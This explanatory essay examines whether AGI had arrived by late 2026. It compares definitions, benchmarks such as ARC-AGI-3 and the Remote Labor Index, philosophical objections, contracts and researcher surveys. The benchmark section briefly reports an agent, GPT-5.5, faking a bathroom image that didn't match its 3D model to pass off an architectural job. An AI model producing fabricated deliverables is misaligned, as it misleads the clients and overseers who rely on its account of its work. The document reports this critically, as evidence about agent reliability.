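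Critics need to show that the abilities AI lacks are central to intelligence. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* makes this argument about bodily experience. Children begin to learn by touching, moving and imitating, and this is supposed to ground their later abstract reasoning. Chen and colleagues' reply about Stephen Hawking doesn't answer this version of the objection, because Hawking had full use of his body until adulthood. The mathematical results are a better reply. Claude supplied crucial steps in a proof about prime numbers without ever having touched anything, so physical experience in childhood seems unnecessary for at least one very abstract kind of reasoning. It may still be necessary for other kinds, such as judging whether a shelf will hold.

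Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a different list in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He complained that AI agents were poor at operating a computer and lacked *continual learning*, meaning they didn't retain what people told them. He thought fixing such problems would take about a decade.

The first complaint has quickly become outdated. When OpenAI's Greg Brockman introduced Astra, he singled out its ability to control a computer and said it could fill out forms and move between web pages "often at superhuman speed". OpenAI was describing its own product, but agents have clearly become much better at such work.

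The second complaint is that a model can't improve at a job over several months as a new employee would. Developers train it on a huge body of text and then fix its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Talking to the model afterwards doesn't change them. Developers work around this by having the harness save notes and feed them back to the model. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning, which shows that this approach can help a lot within one task, but not that notes can replace a year's experience.

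The case of Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery in 1953, suggests that general intelligence doesn't require learning of this kind. After the surgery he could form almost no new lasting memories, but he could still hold a conversation and solve problems, and few people would say that he had lost his intelligence. Chen and colleagues dismiss other requirements with the same kind of argument. But if we define AGI by the tasks a system can do, Molaison's case suggests that this kind of learning is necessary. He couldn't have learned a new profession, and much of people's work consists of tasks they had to learn on the job.

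The blog post *Turing cycles*, a response to Chen and colleagues, suggests that we shouldn't expect a single verdict on whether AI has human-level intelligence. It describes such intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. If that is right, a list of abilities that AI lacks can't by itself show that it lacks general intelligence.

### Paid work

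Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a truly general intelligence would have had more effect on the economy. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, or output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. A small economic effect is weak evidence about ability, because firms can be slow to adopt a technology that works. A more informative test is to give AI agents real jobs and see whether a client would accept the results.

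Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* from projects that professional freelancers had already completed, such as 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and web applications. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied the material, and 240 of 550 candidate projects passed a check for completeness and quality. Half of those 240 took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The benchmark leaves out physical labour and work that requires talking to the client.

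An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The main score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest scores: 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.

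Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. Fable 5 still failed on about five projects out of six. In one of these, the client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. On an architectural job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model.

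AI systems are also poor judges of such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25 per cent. A judge would have to open the 3D file and look around to catch the fake bathroom, and agents are still weak at operating that kind of software. An employer would therefore still need a person to check all of Fable 5's work to find the sixth worth accepting.

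People who think AGI has been achieved can reply that almost any human would fail this benchmark too. The projects come from 23 categories of freelance work, and hardly anyone can design jewellery, animate a film, edit audio and write software to a professional standard. If Chen and colleagues are right that a test of general intelligence shouldn't require what ordinary people can't do, a low score can't show that a model lacks it. This reply is strong if the bar for AGI is an average adult, but it doesn't help those who define AGI as a system that can do most paid work, as OpenAI's charter does.

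The scores also go out of date quickly. The best one rose more than sixfold in less than a year, and the published results stop at Fable 5, so they don't cover Astra or any later model. But even a very high score wouldn't show that a model can do the whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Much of an architect's job is finding out what the client wants, but in these tasks that is already written down.

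### Research without an answer key

Some of the best evidence on how agents handle an open question comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study used papers that two teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. An agent running Opus 4.8 got each paper's question, six days, $3,000 of model use, time on specialised chips and free access to the web. Members of the original teams then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

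The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey of the researchers' collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered a question about this had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

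According to the logs, the agents started with sensible ideas, close to those of the human teams, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. In the study of personas, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five hours. Separate AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and the agents added caveats when they should have rethought the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

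Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and found nearly all the same faults. Nobody has yet published a similar test of Astra, which came out afterwards.

Few adults could write a good NeurIPS paper in six days either, so failing at this level is evidence against the claim that AI has reached expert ability across many fields, but not against the claim that it matches an ordinary person. Some of the faults, however, could have been avoided without any talent for research. A conscientious student would have kept to the page limit and used the rest of the budget.

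The agents also lacked the quick feedback that Lean gives in mathematics, and no program could check whether they had given up on a good idea too early.

### How often is often enough?

Many measurements of AI agents report a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given rate of success. The choice of rate matters a great deal. Suppose that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, and that it completes ten-hour tasks half the time. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

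P(success) = 0.5^(t/10).

For an 80 per cent chance of success, the task can last only about 3.2 hours, and for 99 per cent it has to be shorter than nine minutes. A model with a long horizon at 50 per cent may therefore be unfit for work in which mistakes have serious consequences, unless someone can easily check the results.

Real work is less regular than this. In the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate doesn't fall as projects take humans longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly. This jagged profile makes unreliability harder to manage, because an employer can't judge from the length of a job whether to trust an agent with it.

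People also make mistakes, and we don't call them unintelligent for it. But a competent employee usually knows which tasks are beyond her and asks for help. The faked bathroom and the unspent research budgets suggest that agents of mid-2026 were not good at this.

### The claim that no behaviour could be enough

The objections so far would weaken if AI improved, but other critics think improvement is irrelevant. Alfredo Vannacci, in a letter to *Nature*, objects to comparing minds and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes (Vannacci, 2026, *AI and the human mind*). He argues that when a person behaves intelligently, we have no explanation other than intelligence, but for a language model we do, because engineers designed it to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. He allows that AGI is possible, but says that establishing it would take behaviour that the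 known mechanism can't fully explain.

But "it predicts the next token" describes what engineers trained the system to do, not how it does it. Natural selection shaped brains for survival and reproduction, and people still think. To predict the next line of a new and correct proof, a system must somehow work out what follows from the previous lines, and Vannacci's explanation leaves out how it does this.

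Vannacci's standard is also almost impossible to meet. A full account of any machine's mechanism would explain everything the machine does, and a complete neuroscience would do the same for people. He can say that humans still count as intelligent because we formed the concept of intelligence by observing them. But then intelligence is compatible with a complete explanation of behaviour, and he needs another reason to deny it to machines.

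*No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, by the philosopher Edward Feser in Catholic World Report, first objects to Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence in terms of cognitive tasks. Feser argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". He also considers it too broad, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would include pyrite. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He says skill at mathematics or language normally follows from that capacity but is not the same thing.

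He then compares AI to stage magic. We know that Penn and Teller don't perform real magic, however good the show, because we know they use sleight of hand and illusion. Feser thinks we know in the same way that computers only imitate intelligence. Borrowing terms from the philosopher John Searle, he says that a program responds only to *syntax*, the physical form of symbols, and never to *semantics*, what they mean. In his view, more data may make the imitation more convincing, as practice improves a trick, but can't turn it into understanding. He therefore rejects the idea that intelligence might be the "best explanation" of what AI does, because he thinks the way computers work already settles the matter.

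One weakness in the analogy is that a conjuror only appears to achieve his result, while a model that writes a valid proof has produced a proof, which the proof checker Lean can confirm. Feser could accept this and say that the machine still doesn't grasp what the proof means. But brain cells also respond only to physical signals, and nobody has found one that responds to meanings. If that rules out understanding in a computer, it should also rule it out in a brain, unless human thought involves more than the brain. Feser believes that it does, and argues for this in *Immortal Souls*. Readers who don't share that belief have much less reason to accept his argument.

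Chen and colleagues hold the opposing view, that intelligence is a matter of what a system does and that different materials can support it. Philosophers call this *functionalism*. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the claim that AGI has been achieved to this theory, and he is right that the claim depends heavily on it. Functionalism is a respectable position with serious opponents, and neither a benchmark nor a proof can settle the dispute.

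Feser's position also predicts very little about what AI will be able to do. He doesn't name a task that AI will never perform, and he expects the imitation to improve. AI could take over every office job without giving him a reason to change his mind. Someone who uses "AGI" for a system that matches human *ability* could therefore accept everything he says about understanding and still think that AGI has arrived.

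## How the verdict depends on the definition and the test

People who agree that AGI is a matter of ability still have to say which abilities count, how good a system must be at them, and how to test them. Researchers and companies have given very different answers.

### Intelligence as a formula

The most exact definition is also the hardest to use. In 2007 Shane Legg, who had proposed the name "AGI" a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter defined the "universal intelligence" of an agent π as

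Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. An environment is anything in which the agent can act and collect rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

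An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, especially simple ones. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, see the appeal of a definition that doesn't depend on human likeness, a body or any one kind of task. But nobody can calculate the score. There are infinitely many environments, and no program can find the shortest description of each, because it would have to work out which candidate programs ever finish running, and Turing proved that no general method can do that. The weight given to each environment also depends on the programming language used to describe it. If one language describes chess in 20 fewer bits than another, chess counts about a million times more under the first.

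Even a computable version would not settle whether AGI has been achieved, because the formula has no threshold and nobody knows what a human would score. The AGI Society lists a more practical related test, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which uses a sample of computer-generated environments. Legg now defines AGI more loosely. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, quotes him as calling an AGI an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". Kahn asks which things and which people this definition covers.

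### DeepMind's levels and faculties

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Legg among them, tried to answer both questions with a grid in *Levels of AGI* (2023). One side of the grid separates narrow systems from general ones. The other has levels of performance, which compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
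- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

To reach a level in "Levels of AGI", a general system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals as Emerging AGI and said that nobody had yet built Competent AGI. Under this scheme, some kind of AGI has existed for years, and the remaining question is which level it has reached.

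The paper doesn't fix a set of tasks, so two people can use the grid and still disagree. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester used a similar word for GPT-6 Astra, but applied its own criteria of learning, collaboration and tool-building. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester's analysts concede that Astra's learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable.

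DeepMind's next attempt, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as attention, memory and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). The other two, one of which is social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers consider what a system can do, not how it does it, and think a serious weakness in any faculty will probably prevent a system from doing some things most people can do. They propose testing systems alongside a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. According to Kahn, the bar is the human median on all ten faculties.

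Most people would not meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would reach the median on all ten. The true share is higher, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But even if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would succeed. Chen and colleagues drop any requirement that ordinary people fail, so they would presumably drop this one.

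No model has a full set of results either. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in March in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a competition to build the missing tests. According to Kahn, the prize pool is $200,000, for tests of the five faculties that existing tests cover worst. The DeepMind researchers judged that models at the time were well behind average people at learning from experience, long-term memory and understanding social situations.

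### The AGI score and the choice of average

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this with a numerical score. The test is adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results and that underlies most modern IQ tests. Ten broad abilities from the theory each count for 10 per cent of the score, and a system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI.

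| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

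Memory storage, which scored zero, covers tasks such as remembering a story after a delay or applying a user's correction in later conversations. The score reflects the lack of continual learning that Karpathy complained about. The scheme leaves out motor skills, and it isn't meant to predict which jobs AI can do.

A total of 57 looks like rather more than half of an AGI. But adding up points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks that it shouldn't, and uses a family of averages that allow more or less of this compensation. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the average is

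M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more heavily.

GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its ten scores is zero. Fourati's table gives 16 per cent only because he replaces any zero with a tiny positive number, which keeps the mean above zero. If that number were a million times smaller, the result would be about 4 per cent, with no change in GPT-5. His preferred measure, which averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, gives GPT-5 24 per cent and GPT-4 7 per cent. He puts their ordinary averages at 58 and 27 per cent.

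Someone who sets the threshold for AGI at 50 per cent would therefore count GPT-5 as an AGI on the ordinary average but not on Fourati's. At a threshold of 100 per cent, the choice of average makes no difference, since each of these averages reaches 100 only when all ten scores do. Hendrycks and colleagues use that threshold, so on their definition the choice of average affects how close GPT-5 seems to be to AGI, but not whether it qualifies.

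Fourati argues for balance partly because human abilities depend on one another, and an extreme gap usually comes with impairment. He also points out that a complex machine is often only as good as its weakest part. Both are reasons to distrust GPT-5's ordinary average of 57 per cent. But measures that drop so sharply when one score is zero depend heavily on how researchers divide the mind into abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had counted the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability, with a score halfway between the two, GPT-5's geometric mean over the nine remaining abilities would be about 54 per cent instead of zero. Its ordinary average would rise only to 61 per cent.

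The scores are also old, as Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Anyone making a new assessment would have to decide whether notes saved by a harness count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test underlying abilities, not the tricks that compensate for missing ones, which suggests they would give such notes little credit.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

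Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also raise the question of whether outside memory should count. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that developers can get a high score on a known task by using enough training data. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly reserves the term AGI for a system that could learn every skill that people can, just as efficiently.

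ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of actions taken. About 500 members of the public played its games, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Leaving out the people who failed a level probably makes the baseline harder to beat. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every frontier model tested scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 per cent.

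Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with ARC Prize's Standard harness, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

ARC Prize ran Astra at several settings that control how much it reasons before acting. With the Standard harness, its score varied from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, but with the adapter it stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. This suggests that Astra's main difficulty with the Standard harness was retaining what it had worked out. On the games it solved with both, the adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and used half as many tokens.

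Neither score is a mistake. Under the Standard harness, Astra is in something like the position of a person with amnesia who relies on a notebook. The adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

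Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is still an enormous improvement. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the higher score and a claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

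With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which made the test, had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, so this result counts against its prediction. But efficiency could also mean energy use. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

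ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small, their rules never vary at random, and each has a definite goal, unlike most situations in life. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. When the foundation launched the benchmark, it said a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI. That was sensible, because its definition of AGI refers to *any* skill a human can acquire, and the test covers one family of puzzles. Toby Walsh similarly told *Information Age*, the magazine of ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that he doubts there will ever be a single test of something general.

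### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard, because the systems must do better than people, not just match them, and must work without constant direction. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, so on a literal reading, jobs such as nursing and plumbing count as economically valuable work.

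The definition doesn't explain how to measure "most". We could count occupations, hours or wages, and the answers would differ. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" suggested by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it based on its performance without knowing that it is an AI. Mann sets the threshold at half of all jobs, weighted by the money they represent, though he prefers to call a system that reaches it "transformative AI".

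Small changes in wording can change the verdict. Fletcher and Khan quote Google's definition of AGI, which refers to "most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft's description, which refers to "all tasks". A system that matched people at three-quarters of cognitive tasks but couldn't lift a box would satisfy Google's definition but not Microsoft's description.

The newest evidence on Astra comes from OpenAI's own benchmark results, which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares with the charter's definition. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes a task, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7 per cent at 75 minutes. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a collection of office work, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whole workflows. These are large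 gains in autonomy, but none of the benchmarks is a sample of work across the economy, and agents were still failing most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index when its latest results came out. The evidence doesn't show that Astra meets the charter's definition, and OpenAI hasn't formally claimed that it does.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

OpenAI had a practical reason to be careful about that claim. When Microsoft first invested a billion dollars in the company in 2019, their agreement gave Microsoft commercial rights to OpenAI's models, but not to AGI. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. These terms were intended to keep the most powerful technology under the non-profit's control, but they also made the limit of a very valuable licence depend on a vague term.

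In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two later versions of it were already a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, Microsoft's right to use them would have been in doubt.

Microsoft and OpenAI also agreed on a financial definition. Kahn cites a 2024 report in The Information that the contract for Microsoft's further $10 billion investment in 2023 described AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was nowhere near that, and reportedly burned through $8 billion in cash in 2025. The definition gave lawyers something to measure, but profit depends more on how a company runs its business than on how capable its technology is. A popular chatbot without general intelligence might earn that much, and a company that gave an AGI away would earn nothing from it.

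Under a new agreement in October 2025, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had achieved AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Fletcher and Khan warn that a contractual threshold like this can reward delay and ambiguity, even when the technology hasn't changed.

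Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. A declaration of AGI would now change little between the two companies.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a public bet on 30 December 2024. They agreed that an AI able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of generality. As Marcus and Brundage set them out, the tasks are:

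1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and explain the characters' motives.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality books.
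8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries.
10. Turn arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The AI is allowed little or no human help on tasks 7 to 9. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the ten tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two require experts, and four test the limits of the most able people. A panel of judges will decide, and may allow about a million dollars of computing per task. The AI can be adapted somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

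The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This is one party's opinion, since the judges haven't ruled on any of them. It also predates the Riemann proof, which bears on two of the tasks. The proof may be good enough for the ninth, but Levent Alpöge's part in it looks like more than "little or no human involvement". The tenth now seems close, since AI systems have produced very long proofs that a computer can check, but to pass, an AI would have to convert all 20 papers in a sample from different areas of mathematics into that form.

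Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, which is a reasonable objection to using the list as a definition. An AI must complete eight tasks, and only six are below the highest tier, so it needs at least two from that tier, where hardly any human could manage even one. But under the terms of the bet, success is strong evidence of generality, not a requirement for it. Marcus also co-authored, with Hendrycks, a definition that requires no more than the abilities of a well-educated adult.

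### The AGI Society's comparison

OpenAI's Greg Brockman had said "I do think we're there", but neither he nor Jensen Huang had named a definition or a test. So on 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society compared the model with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades.

Some of the tests on its list are well known. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. In Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to earn a university degree, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires it to do the jobs that people are paid to do. The list also includes Atari games, robotics, driving and the Marcus–Brundage tasks.

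Nobody had tested Astra against most of these. According to Diario TI, the Society distinguished between direct results, results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It concluded that the published evidence didn't yet support the claim that Astra was an AGI. This is weaker than a finding that Astra isn't one, because Astra may have abilities that haven't been tested.

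The Society also warned against pooling the achievements of several systems. For example, a more capable internal model had produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. Generality is supposed to belong to one system, and if we credit it to "AI" as a whole, a chess program and a translation program together start to look general.

### Whether the question has an answer

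Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim of AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless it specifies a family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, a measure of success, and a budget of time, computing and other resources. "Human-level intelligence" specifies none of these, and humans differ too much to supply a standard. "Can solve any problem" is an impossible standard because some problems have no computable solution.

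Whether a system passes can depend on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose a system succeeds at every office task and fails at every manual one, and we require a 90 per cent success rate. The system passes if office tasks make up 95 per cent of the mix, but fails badly if they make up half. We cannot determine which mix is right by experimenting on the system.

Majumdar goes further, claiming that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as an AGI. Whether this is true depends on what "small" means. Replacing one per cent of the tasks can change the average success rate by at most one percentage point, so the verdict can change only for a system already that close to the threshold. A slight change to *every* task, such as rewording all the questions, could change the success rate far more. He also proves that no program can correctly decide for every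 possible system whether it is an AGI. That doesn't prevent us from judging particular systems, just as programmers know that many particular programs stop even though no program can decide this for every program.

The standard may also change over time. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova says that people saw knowing many facts as a hallmark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet, and now value quick reasoning more.

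AGI is still a meaningful term. "Bald" has no exact threshold, but some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Philosophers who study vagueness often say that a claim using a vague word is true if it holds on every reasonable precise definition of the word, false if it holds on none, and otherwise indeterminate. A pocket calculator is not an AGI on any of the definitions here that have a threshold. A system that beat the best humans at every mental and physical task, learned each as fast as they did and needed no supervision would be an AGI on nearly all of them.

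Astra is between these extremes. It is far above the Emerging level that DeepMind gave to the chatbots of 2023, but nobody has shown that it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter or reaches the human median on all ten faculties. So without a specified definition, the claim that AGI has arrived was probably indeterminate in September 2026. It could become clearly true if later systems also satisfied the stricter definitions. Much of the dispute is about facts that don't depend on how AGI is defined, such as whether a model can retain what it learns and use it days later.

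### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Test | Latest result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments | None possible in full | None | None; the formula has no threshold |
| *Levels of AGI*: breadth and level of performance | No fixed set of tasks | Chatbots of 2023 rated Emerging; Forrester calls Astra barely competent on its own criteria | AGI at a low level since 2023; higher level disputed |
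| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*: human median on ten faculties | Comparison with a sample of adults; tests for five faculties still weak | No full set of scores | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's abilities | Ten abilities worth 10% each | GPT-5: 57%; no 2026 model listed by August 2026 | GPT-5 is not AGI; newer models unscored |
| Fourati: the same abilities, in balance | Average over stricter and looser means | GPT-5: 24% | GPT-5 is not AGI, and is further away |
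| ARC Prize: learning any human skill as efficiently as a human | ARC-AGI-3, which covers part of the definition | Astra: 62.7% (Standard), 99.9% (Provider Adapter) | Test passed with the adapter; AGI not shown |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | No official test | Astra: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not shown; OpenAI has made no formal claim |
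| OpenAI–Microsoft contract of 2023: $100 billion in profits | Company accounts | OpenAI reportedly burned $8 billion in cash in 2025 | Not met |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Panel of judges, by the end of 2027 | None passed by September 2026, according to Marcus | Open |

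## What researchers and forecasters judge about AGI's arrival

Most surveys of AI researchers ask when AGI will arrive, not whether it has. One exception is a poll of 103 people who had published or contributed to research on AI, which the technology news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra's launch. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five, and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible.

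Roughly one researcher in five agreed with Jensen Huang. With a sample of only 103, chance could shift that figure by about eight percentage points either way, and the sample may not be typical of the field. The definition is also loose enough that a "yes" could mean little more than Chen and colleagues' claim that current models have reached the level of ordinary people.

In the same poll, 52.4 per cent thought that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. In an earlier survey of 475 respondents, published in March 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. We can't infer from the two figures that researchers have changed their minds, because different people were answering different questions. Neither question was about dates, and someone who believes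 a breakthrough is necessary may still expect it next year.

### Two forecasts with dates

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks when there will be a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the latest round, in December 2024, it invited people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent 19,874 invitations, received responses to about 10 per cent of them and analysed 1,580 answers. The combined forecast was 2042, compared with 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

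The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It also surveys superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments on other subjects. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

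In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Of the experts and superforecasters who took part, 264 had also answered the panel's first round.

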